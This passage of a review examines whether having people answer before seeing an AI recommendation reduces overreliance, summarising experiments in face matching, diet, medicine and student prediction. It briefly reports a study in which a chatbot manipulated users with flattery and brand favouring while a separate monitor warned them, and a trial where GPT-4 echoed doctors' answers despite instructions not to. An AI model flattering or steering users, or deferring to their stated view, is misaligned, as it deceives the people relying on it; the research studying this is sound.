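People who asked for the recommendation agreed with it more often than people who saw it automatically, mainly when it was right. People who asked for the rating agreed with the recommendation less often than people who saw the rating automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for a recommendation when they were undecided and for a rating when they already doubted the recommendation.

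According to the paper's abstract, on-demand ratings reduced overreliance, but the evidence for this is weak. When the AI was wrong, people who had asked for the rating had the highest average accuracy, but the difference was not significant. In the regression, which accounts for differences between people and between pairs, they did slightly worse than people who saw the rating automatically.

### Why people who ask are different

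Participants decided for themselves when to ask, so the trials in which they asked differ from the others in more than what was on the screen. Suppose a doctor is undecided about 25 of 100 X-rays and follows the AI on all of them. The doctor is sure about the other 75 and ignores the AI, but happens to agree with it on 60. If the recommendation is always visible, the doctor agrees with the AI on 85% of the X-rays.

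Now suppose the recommendation is hidden and the doctor requests it only when undecided. The doctor agrees with the AI on 100% of the X-rays for which they request it and 80% of the rest. Comparing the 100% with the earlier 85% would suggest that asking for a recommendation makes people follow it more, even though the doctor gave the same answer to each of the 100 X-rays as before.

Hiding the explanation until the doctor asks for it can create the opposite illusion, that explanations reduce agreement with the AI. Suppose a doctor sees the AI's recommendation on all 100 X-rays but asks for the coloured patch only on the 10 where the recommendation looks wrong. The doctor rejects 5 of those 10 recommendations and accepts the other 90 without seeing the patch. Agreement is 50% with the patch and 100% without it, even if the patch never changed the doctor's mind.

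The regression can't remove this problem because it accounts for how hard each pair of faces is and how good each person is at matching them, but not for how sure a person felt about a particular pair. People who did not ask for the recommendation when it was wrong were 81% accurate. They may have benefited from not seeing it, or they may have left it hidden because they could already see the right answer.

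Comparing all the trials under one display with all the trials under the other avoids the problem, because participants had no control over which pairs came with which display. In that comparison, hiding the recommendation had a small effect on accuracy, and hiding the rating had no detectable effect. To learn what the recommendation does for people who want it, researchers could grant a random half of the requests to see it. The people they refused would be just as undecided as the people who saw it.

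The doubts that led people to ask for a rating were also a poor guide to whether the AI was wrong. People asked more often when the recommendation was wrong, but the AI was wrong so rarely that about 88% of their requests concerned a correct recommendation.

Kokje and colleagues contrast their result with an object-classification experiment by Papenkordt (2024), in which people who asked for an explanation followed the AI more, rejecting fewer correct recommendations but accepting just as many wrong ones. Papenkordt's explanations described the object's features in words and stated how certain the AI was, so they may have been more convincing than a similarity rating. But the people who asked for them may also have been undecided rather than sceptical, in which case they might have followed the AI more often even without an explanation.

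## Whether answering first reduces overreliance

Designers who favour the two-step workflow mostly hope that people will catch more of the AI's mistakes if they have already answered for themselves. The workflow is one form of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where doctors may work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative. Doctors can also take courses on common errors of judgement, but Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that interventions at the time of the decision improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

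### The argument and the objections to it

The argument for answering first has four steps:

1. People who see the AI's recommendation and explanation from the start seldom check the explanation.
2. Having to give an answer makes them study the case.
3. People who have studied the case can recognise a bad explanation.
4. They therefore accept fewer wrong recommendations, without rejecting more correct ones.

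If people seldom check explanations, seeing them before answering is not necessarily the reason. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In their maze experiments, an explanation that people could check at a glance was enough to reduce overreliance. They see cognitive forcing as another way to change the effort involved. A doctor who has already studied the wrist has done much of the work needed to check the coloured patch, so finishing the check takes little effort. If they are right, answering first should help only in tasks where working on the case makes the explanation easier to check.

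Requiring people to answer first also doesn't guarantee that they study the case. A doctor who knows the AI's output comes next can enter the more likely diagnosis and wait for the output. This is especially tempting in experiments where participants know that only their final answer earns money.

Knowing the case well helps only if the explanation for a wrong answer contains something visibly wrong. Suppose an AI predicts that a student with good grades will drop out, and gives unpaid tuition fees as its main reason. The student really does owe the fees. Someone who has read the file carefully will find nothing false in the explanation, even if the student later graduates. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) adds the objection that AI systems with cognitive forcing still explain only their own answer. A person who had decided on "will graduate" gets reasons for "will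 drop out" and no help in judging their own reasons. (The contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment did offer such a comparison, but people who saw them after a first answer overrelied as much as anyone else.)

The last step is the most doubtful. To accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, people have to get better at telling them apart. Answering first might only make them more reluctant to change their minds. A doctor who answers first may defend "no fracture" as firmly when it is mistaken as when it is correct. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, this happened in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where cognitive forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

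### The food experiment

That experiment is the usual source for the claim that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance on AI. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people in the United States, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. Each choice had about ten options.

Some people worked without AI. Others used one of two ordinary designs, which showed the recommendation and explanation with the picture. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs made people answer first, click a button to see the AI's output, or wait 30 seconds for it. All three delayed both the recommendation and the explanation.

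Each participant tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The simulated AI was wrong on three of every 12 questions. Each time, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing the one with the second most. If it missed the rice, for example, it also left rice off its list of the ingredients on the plate, so anyone who looked properly at the meal had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

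| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient the AI recommended | not reported | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the correct ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | not reported | 30% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The drop from 64% to 48% is statistically significant, but the drop from 30% to 26% is not. The choice of what to remove is the better measure, because the AI made its mistake there. Even on that measure, people with a forcing design did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong recommendation.

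The AI may not have caused all of the remaining 48%. About half of the people without AI also removed the wrong ingredient, and the one with the second most carbohydrates is easy to choose by mistake. The answer-first design recorded what people chose before they saw the AI's output, so the researchers could have separated these mistakes from the ones the AI caused, but they did not report the split.

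The experiment also roughly supports the complaint by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Over all 12 questions, people removed the correct ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs. These totals, combined with people's scores on the questions the AI got wrong, imply that they were right on about 72% of the other questions with the ordinary designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing seems to have made people reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. The researchers did not test this difference separately, and it could be due to chance.

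### What the experiment showed about answering first

Buçinca and colleagues compared the three forcing designs as a group with the two ordinary designs as a group, and published no separate overreliance figures for the answer-first design, so they did not show that answering first works by itself. They reported that the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but this is weak evidence that each of them works. Judging by the number of decisions they analysed, each design had about 44 people, each of whom saw only three wrong recommendations, so they could have missed even a large difference between designs.

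Separate figures would be useful because the on-demand display could have produced much of the pooled effect by reducing how many recommendations people saw, without making anyone better at judging them. A wrong recommendation can't mislead someone who never clicks the button to see it.

Later researchers have often overlooked this. Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making*, credit the answer-first design with the reduction in overreliance, as do Spillner and colleagues. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports experiments on face matching, also cites the 2021 experiment to support deciding before seeing the AI's prediction, but calls the evidence preliminary.

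### Who disliked forcing, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people least liked the designs that reduced overreliance most. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64), but they did not find the task harder. The differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant.

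The conclusion rests more on correlations. When the AI was wrong, higher trust and preference ratings went with fewer correct decisions. One would expect that in any design, because people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its wrong answers. The correlations therefore don't show that a design has to be unpleasant to be effective.

People outside an experiment can also stop using a tool that annoys them. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such designs more readily than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand mental effort.

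The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thought. Forcing benefited people high in this trait more than people low in it.

| When the AI was wrong | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| **High need for cognition:** removed the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% |
| Removed the correct ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% |
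| **Low need for cognition:** removed the AI's ingredient | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the correct ingredient | 9% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 3% | 6% |

Overreliance fell by 20 points in the high group and 13 points in the low group, and only the drop in the high group was significant. But the high group started with more overreliance, and in both groups it fell by about a quarter. Both groups also became significantly better at finding the correct ingredient, by similar amounts. The best evidence for unequal benefits is that the share of people who got both choices right rose significantly only in the high group. However, the paper reports no test of whether the gains differed between the groups, and a significant gain in one and a non-significant gain in the other doesn't establish that they did.

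People high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, overrelied more because people low in it made mistakes that differed from the AI's. Overreliance counts only mistakes that match the AI's, so a group can have a low rate because it makes many other mistakes. With the ordinary designs, the low group chose 38% of the time to remove a wrong ingredient that the AI had not recommended, compared with 16% in the high group.

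*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* uses this finding as one reason to treat need for cognition as an important difference between users. The evidence that it matters is somewhat thin.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Spillner and colleagues tested the two-step workflow by itself and found that it increased overreliance. They analysed the answers of 298 people, who imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Participants learned whether their answers were right only at the end of the study.

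The researchers varied both the workflow and the presence of an explanation, creating four groups of 72 to 78 people. The explanation listed the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction and highlighted them in the student's record. For the groups without an explanation, the two workflows differed only in when the recommendation appeared, but for the groups with one, the timing of the recommendation and the explanation changed together.

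The AI was simulated here too, and it was wrong about four of the 15 students. People in the two-step workflow were significantly more likely to end up with its wrong answer (logistic regression coefficient 0.46, p = .001). Their odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step workflow. If people in the one-step workflow accepted half of the wrong recommendations, people in the two-step workflow would accept about 61%.

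Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance, and the workflow's effect did not depend significantly on whether people saw an explanation. Changing when the recommendation appeared therefore seems to have been enough to produce the increase.

Spillner and colleagues report in their results section and conclusion that overreliance went up with the 2-step setup. In the abstract, they write only that they found "no evidence that a 2-step setup reduces overreliance", which is true but would lead a reader to think the setup made no difference.

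There is some reason for the caution, because everyone saw the same 15 students and the whole result concerns four wrong predictions. The regression allowed for some students being harder to judge than others, but it assumed that the workflow had the same effect on each of them. If the effect varies between students, four is a small sample, and the p-value of .001 makes the result look more general than it is.

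Explanations raised how much people said they trusted the AI in one workflow and lowered it in the other. The table shows average trust on a five-point scale.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step workflow | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step workflow | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Explanations were associated with higher trust only when people had answered first, possibly because they could compare the AI's reasons with their own and were reassured when the two matched. But trust can't explain the increase in overreliance, because among people who saw no explanation, those who answered first trusted the AI slightly less and still accepted more of its mistakes.

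### Why the results might differ

The results may not conflict. If the button and the 30-second wait caused most of the reduction in the food experiment, answering first could have had no effect there, or even done some harm. The pooled figures can't rule this out.

In one small study, however, answering first did seem to reduce overreliance by itself. Swaroop and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules, and participants had to work out which medicine the rules allowed. Most aliens had two acceptable medicines, one better than the other. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 30% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. It explained its recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine under the rules. Participants saw the recommendation and explanation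 together, either with the case or after giving a first answer.

When the AI recommended a medicine that was not the best one, people chose it 48% of the time if they saw the recommendation from the start and 14% of the time if they answered first. People who answered first never switched to a worse medicine because the AI recommended it, so the 14% must all be cases where they had already chosen that medicine on their own.

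This large difference comes from pilot studies with 15 to 20 people each, and the researchers gave no p-values because the samples were small. "Overreliance" is also a harsh word for much of the 48%, because in three-quarters of these cases the AI's medicine was acceptable, just not the best. Participants had 15 or 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could, so someone who confirmed that the AI's medicine worked and moved on was arguably using their time well.

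The AI's accuracy probably doesn't explain the different results, since it was right 75% of the time in the food experiment and 73% in the student experiment. But people were less accurate without the AI in the food experiment, where they found the right ingredient 42% of the time, than in the student experiment, where 67% of first answers were correct. People in the food experiment therefore had more to gain from following the AI, which may be why they followed it so readily when it appeared immediately. If so, there was more overreliance for any forcing design to remove.

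Differences in stakes don't explain the experiments' differing results well either. The decisions had no real consequences in any of them, though Buçinca and colleagues and Swaroop and colleagues paid a $3 bonus to the best performers. The face-matching researchers suggest that people may agree with an AI more readily when mistakes have no consequences. Spillner and colleagues expected low stakes to reduce overreliance in the two-step workflow, because people who didn't care could keep their first answer. They therefore found the increase they observed all the more surprising.

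In the student experiment, self-rated knowledge had no significant effect on overreliance and didn't change the effect of the workflow. Knowledge could still matter, because people need to know something about a case to resist bad advice about it, and these ratings may not measure the relevant knowledge. Two-thirds of participants thought they knew enough for the task, and 108 were students themselves, but being a student doesn't teach people which second-year students in Portugal are likely to drop out.

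Spillner and colleagues propose that people who spent considerable time on a first answer were then more open to the AI's suggestion. Their data only weakly support this, since participants averaged only seven seconds per task. In the related experiment on student outcomes, people who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to switch, the opposite of what the proposal predicts.

A simpler possibility is that the two-step workflow makes people notice the AI. In a one-step workflow, someone can read the student's record and answer without looking at the recommendation. In the two-step workflow, the recommendation is the only new thing on the screen at the second step, and the person has to respond to it. If so, answering first makes people consider both the case and the AI's advice more, which could increase or decrease their reliance on the AI overall. Researchers could test this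 by tracking where people look, or by asking people in the one-step workflow to repeat the recommendation before they answer.

The most promising explanation is that the tasks differed in how easily people could check the AI. This table adds the last of the three face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues (Experiment 2), in which the delayed recommendation appeared only if it contradicted the first answer. The overreliance figures cover all cases where the AI's answer was wrong (or, for the aliens, not the best).

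| Task | Can people check the AI's answer? | AI's output from the start | AI's output after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien medicines | Yes, by following the rules | 48% | 14% |
| Face matching | Only by looking again | 28% | 38% |
| Student outcomes | No, the outcome is in the future | lower | odds about 1.6 times as high |

Someone who has worked through an alien's symptoms knows why their medicine is right and can see where the AI's reasoning goes wrong, whereas someone who has guessed that a student will graduate has only a hunch, which the AI's disagreement is a fair reason to doubt. The food experiment fits this pattern, because the missing ingredient was visible on the plate. The account based on the effort of checking would predict these results.

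Three tasks are limited evidence for a pattern, and they differ in many other ways. A direct test would use one task and vary both the workflow and how easily people could check the explanation. In the food experiment, for instance, half of the participants could see the AI's list of recognised ingredients and half could not. If ease of checking accounts for the pattern, answering first should reduce overreliance mainly among people who can see the list.

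Answering first can lower people's agreement with an AI even when they can't check its answer, as it did among the veterinary radiologists. But lower agreement can include rejecting correct recommendations, and the decision-theoretic reanalysis of the rearrest experiment showed no sign that answering first made people better at choosing when to follow the tool.

### Forcing with language models

Language models raise a further difficulty because people usually have a conversation with them instead of receiving one recommendation per case. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at set points, for example with flattery or by favouring a brand. When it did, some people saw a warning from a separate monitoring program, and others saw the same warning and also had to write a reply to it.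 Two more groups received a briefing beforehand, one with a writing exercise and one without.

People without any protection went along with the chatbot in 71.7% of decisions. The plain warning reduced this significantly, to 53.7%. The group that had to write a reply did not differ significantly from the unprotected group. The researchers hypothesize that writing a reply may use up attention people need to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With 30 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit of writing.

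This experiment tested cognitive forcing but not answering first. The chatbot's message came before the forced reply, so nobody had recorded their own view when they read it, and the recommendation came at the same point for everyone. The experiment does count against the general idea that more effort means more protection. As further evidence, *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from a biased AI when they made decisions about mental health emergencies.

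*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) varied whether doctors or the model answered first. In the trial, 70 doctors in the United States received up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. Of these, 27 saw the model's diagnoses, reasons and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted their answers into the chat with the case and could revise them after reading the model's response. The trial therefore changed the timing of the recommendation and the explanation together.

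The trial measured the quality of the doctors' answers, not how often they accepted wrong advice. The closest measure of overreliance comes from the group that answered first. After these doctors read the model's response, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In some of those 12 cases, the doctor may have given up a better answer because of the model's response. The other group gave no first answers, so it has no equivalent figure.

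In the trial, the model's own answers shifted towards the doctor's, a problem that can't arise with a simulated AI whose answers are fixed. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group, matched by patient. When the model had received the doctor's answers along with the case, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had received only the case. This happened even though the model had been instructed to disregard the doctor's input.

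The argument for answering first assumes that the person's answer doesn't change the AI's recommendation, so the person can use the recommendation to check their own view. If a doctor types "sprain" and this makes the model more likely to suggest a sprain, the model's agreement is little evidence that the doctor is right. The problem is worst when the doctor's first answer is wrong, because the model may not raise a disagreement that might have prompted the doctor to reconsider. Designers can avoid this by having the model make its recommendation from the case alone before it receives the doctor's answer.

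## Whether the order changes the accuracy of decisions

People who accept fewer wrong recommendations may also reject more correct ones, so their decisions aren't necessarily better. Suppose a loan officer predicts whether each of 1,000 applicants will repay, with the help of an AI that is right about 850 of them. If the officer sees each recommendation from the start, they accept 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. If the officer answers first, those rates fall to 80% and 50%.

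| | Recommendation from the start | Recommendation after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (out of 850) | 765 | 680 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (out of 150) | 60 | 75 |
| Applicants judged correctly | 825 | 755 |

Answering first lowers the officer's overreliance from 60% to 50% but leads to 70 more mistakes. The officer rejects 15 more wrong recommendations but also 85 more correct ones, because the AI makes so few wrong recommendations.

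If p is the AI's accuracy on a yes-or-no question, a new workflow that lowers overreliance and raises underreliance improves accuracy only if:

fall in overreliance > p / (1 − p) × rise in underreliance

For decisions to become more accurate with the loan officer's AI, overreliance has to fall by more than 5.7 points for every point that underreliance rises. For an AI that is right 60% of the time, the figure is 1.5 points. The required fall is larger when questions have more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong recommendation may pick another wrong answer.

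Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight. A hospital that would accept ten unnecessary casts to avoid one missed fracture could reasonably choose the less accurate workflow if that workflow led to fewer missed fractures.

In an early comparison of workflows, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked laypeople to predict risk for criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a statistical tool. For defendants, the tool used five facts, including age and number of prior arrests, to estimate the chance that someone released before trial would miss a court date or be arrested again. The researchers tried several ways of presenting the estimate. In one, people made their own prediction before they saw the estimate and could then revise it.

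Almost every design made predictions more accurate than they were without the tool. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment as evidence that answering first improves accuracy. If it does, this is probably not because people got better at spotting the tool's mistakes, since under every design they misjudged both their own accuracy and the tool's, and did not rely on the tool more when it performed better. Their use of the tool also showed racial bias under every design. Green and Chen count this as a separate failure because they hold that decisions should be fair and reliable as well as accurate.

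### Knee scans and heart traces

By contrast, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which Italian doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the AI's recommendation from the start. The experiments also varied whether the AI gave an explanation.

In the first experiment, 12 radiologists judged 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They used a one-step workflow for half of the scans and a two-step workflow for the other half. Within each half, 60 scans came with only a recommendation, and 60 also came with an explanation, a coloured map of the regions that had counted most. The order therefore changed the timing of only the recommendation in some conditions, and of both the recommendation and the explanation in others.

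In the second study, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. A simulated AI diagnosed 14 of them correctly. One group of 23 saw the AI's diagnosis with the trace, while the other 21 gave their own diagnosis before seeing it. Both groups then saw a written explanation and could revise their answers, so the groups differed only in when they saw the AI's diagnosis. A cardiologist had written the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant.

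| Share of correct diagnoses | Knee, less specialised | Knee, more specialised | ECG, novices | ECG, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77% | 81% | 45% | 66% |
| Own answer, then recommendation | 84% | 85% | 63% | 68% |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 73% | 80% | 67% | 69% |
| Recommendation from the start | 81% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Recommendation from the start, plus explanation | 83% | 86% | 82% | 82% |

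The effect of order was statistically significant in both experiments, but in the knee experiment it came entirely from the scans with a map. When the 12 radiologists saw only a recommendation, their accuracy averaged about 85% after giving their own first answer and 84% in the one-step workflow. When they also saw a map, it averaged about 78% after a first answer and 85% in the one-step workflow. The 78% is slightly below their 80% accuracy without any AI.

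Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the map made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right. Radiologists who had answered first were significantly less likely to keep a correct answer against a wrong recommendation if they saw a map. But a persuasive map should also do some harm in a one-step workflow, and it did none there. None of the differences between individual conditions was significant, and each condition used only 60 of the scans. Unless the researchers varied which 60 scans each radiologist saw in each condition, one condition may just have had harder scans.

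The ECG results are more striking and harder to believe. Novices who saw the recommendation from the start got 83% right, or 16.6 of the 20 traces. Even if they accepted all 14 correct recommendations, they must also have been right on 2.6 (43%) of the 6 traces that the AI got wrong. Novices in the other group got 45% of all traces right without help. The first group would therefore have had to follow every correct recommendation and hardly be misled by the wrong ones.

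Missing data could be part of the explanation. The researchers report 1,352 responses, but there would have been 2,180 if every reader had answered at every stage. The AI was right on all of the first five traces by design, so readers who gave up early would have seen an AI that was right more than 70% of the time. If more readers gave up early in the one-step group, that group's accuracy would be too high. The one-step group also gave no unaided answers, so there is no way to check that it was as skilled as the other group.

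Cabitza and colleagues expected the opposite result, and offer two explanations for what they found. Doctors who have already answered may cling to their answer if the AI contradicts it, and stop thinking if the AI agrees. Or an early recommendation may replace the doctor's own gut reaction, which leaves the doctor free to examine the recommendation critically. The second explanation reverses the usual dual-process argument that an early recommendation stops people from thinking.

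Despite their results, they advise hospitals to ask doctors for their unaided answers first when introducing an AI, and again at regular intervals. Without a record of these answers, a hospital can't tell whether its doctors are losing their skills or whether the AI is improving their decisions.

### Breast ultrasound

Radiologists also did better with early advice in an experiment on breast ultrasound. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists rated how likely 500 lesions were to be cancerous. The software gave each lesion a score from 0 to 1 and one of four labels from "benign" to "malignant". It gave no reasons, so the experiment tested only the timing of a recommendation, without an explanation.

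The radiologists rated each lesion on their own, then rated it again after seeing the software's output. At least four weeks later, they rated 450 of the lesions with the output in view from the start. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect accuracy gives 1.

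| Radiologist | Alone | Output after own rating | Output from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

On average, the radiologists' AUC improved about twice as much when they saw the software's output from the start (the one-step workflow) as when they saw it after their own reading (the two-step workflow). The improvement over reading alone was significant for all three radiologists in the one-step workflow and for none in the two-step workflow. These tests did not compare the two workflows with each other. The software alone had an AUC of 0.86, so all three radiologists would have done better by copying its output.

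All three radiologists used the two-step workflow first, which makes the comparison unfair. By the second session, they had already practised on all 500 lesions and seen the software's output for each. The second session included 50 lesions without any output. Better ratings on these would have been a sign of practice, but Barinov and colleagues used them only to measure each radiologist's consistency. At least one author is also affiliated with Koios Medical, a company that develops medical AI.

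When radiologists saw the software's output from the start, any two of them agreed with each other more closely than a single radiologist agreed with their own unaided ratings from the first session. Much of that agreement must come from the software, which again makes second opinions less independent.

Earlier research on software that searches images for suspicious spots had found little difference between the two orders. Barinov and colleagues argue that searching differs from diagnosing because a radiologist who has finished searching can add the software's spots to their own list, whereas one who has judged a lesion harmless has to give up that judgement to accept the software's. The veterinary radiologists' results fit this account. They looked for 33 possible findings on each X-ray, and their accuracy was 91% in one workflow and 90% in the other. The knee radiologists' results fit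 it less well, because they did equally well in both orders when they saw only a recommendation.

### A language model as first or second opinion

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) is the preprint of a trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. The AI's recommendation and its reasons both came before the doctor's own judgement in one group and after it in the other. The preprint reports how good the doctors' answers were in each order. Two or more specialists, who did not know which group an answer came from, marked it on a 19-point scale. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

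Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference of 3.0 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). This doesn't show that the order is unimportant, because the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which make up 4 of the 19 points on the marking scale, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored a statistically significant 8.9 percentage points higher. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

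Both groups beat the unaided score of 75%, which comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the model second. Neither group beat the model, which scored 87% according to the preprint's results section and 90% according to its abstract.

In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), doctors worked on the same cases with an ordinary version of the model and did not improve significantly. The version in the later trial also compared the doctor's answers with its own and criticised both, which may have helped more than either order did. However, the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with such models, as 8% were first-time users, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

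The trial can't isolate the effect of order on the doctors, because the order also changed the advice. When the model received the doctor's answers along with the case, it tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses and next steps. Its suggested next steps included all of the doctor's own in 52% of the cases examined, compared with 24% when it received only the case. Doctors in the second-opinion group may have improved less because they resisted the model's advice, or because the advice contained less that was new to them.

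### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people and AI systems both shift towards an answer they have already seen, designers could keep each from seeing the other's answer. Berger and colleagues propose such a procedure, called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person makes the final judgement. Neither person sees the AI's recommendation or an explanation before deciding.

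Their formula for the accuracy of this procedure assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to people's and that both people are equally accurate. With h for a person's accuracy and a for the AI's:

accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The second term covers cases in which only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and the third term covers cases in which only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the three terms add up to an accuracy of 86%, which is higher than that of a person or the AI alone.

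For a person who sees the AI's advice after a first answer, the formula uses two other rates. H is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it contradicts them and is right, and F is how often they adopt it when it contradicts them and is wrong:

accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

With the pooled rates from the 10 datasets, 34% for H and 20% for F, the same person and AI would reach only 79%.

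Real mistakes are related, since a blurred photograph can mislead everyone. The next table therefore uses the pooled averages from the 10 datasets instead of the formula's assumptions. In these data, when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time.

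| Out of 100 cases | Cases | Correct if the first person sees the advice and may revise | Correct if a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total correct | 100 | 73 | 77 |

The researchers' own, more careful estimate of the advantage is 4.5 points, and the tree was more accurate than advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. They also compared the tree with advice plus explanations under 16 sets of conditions. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in two, and worse in three. All three were in the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where a second person's judgement was little more accurate than chance.

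The tree makes overreliance worse, in the sense that more final answers agree with the AI when the AI is wrong. In those cases, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who received advice. When the AI was right, which happened more than three times as often, the tree was about 10 points more accurate. The tree was therefore more accurate overall, even though a comparison based only on overreliance would favor giving people advice.

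Berger and colleagues mainly blame people's poor ability to tell good advice from bad, but the pooled averages suggest that reluctance to follow the AI matters at least as much. If people had the same weak ability (a d′ of 0.43) but leaned strongly towards accepting advice, adopting 91% of the correct answers that contradicted them and 82% of the wrong ones, they would get about 77% or 78% of cases right. That would match the tree's accuracy without needing a second person, but so would the AI alone, which was right in 77% of cases. These averages hide large differences between tasks, and on some tasks people would not have matched the tree however much they deferred to the AI.

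A drawback of the tree is that it needed a second person in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also did worse than advice if that person was among the least accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest that junior staff could judge every case and senior staff only the disputed ones.

Nobody in these datasets worked this way, since the researchers recombined answers people had given for other purposes. A senior doctor who receives only disputed cases would know that each one is difficult and that someone has already disagreed with the AI about it. That knowledge might make the doctor more careful, or lead them to guess what the AI had said.

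Berger and colleagues accept that a human expert has to be accountable for the decision, and point out that a person always approves the final choice. On a yes-or-no question, at least one person has indeed reached the final answer independently. But if the second doctor overrules the first, the first may still have to treat the patient, and the second may never meet them. When the first doctor and the AI agree, nobody checks whether they agree for good reasons. A doctor who receives advice in the ordinary way sees everything and can explain to the patient why they accepted or rejected the advice. The tree could keep that advantage if one named doctor reviewed the result and both sets of reasons before acting, but that doctor might then overrule the tree and lose some of its accuracy.

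### Time costs, and choosing the order case by case

Answering before seeing the AI's opinion can also take longer. In the trial with GPT-4, doctors who answered first spent 688 seconds per case, against 631 for those who saw the model's opinion first. This difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. The veterinary radiologists took about the same time in both workflows.

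Swaroop and colleagues measured this drawback with the puzzles in which people prescribe medicines to sick aliens. In the larger of their two main experiments, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Half were put under time pressure, with an on-screen countdown and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. The experiment again changed the timing of the recommendation and explanation together. A second-best medicine earned half credit for accuracy, but accepting one on the AI's recommendation still counted as overreliance.

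| | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No time pressure:** AI from the start | 77% | 76 | 41% |
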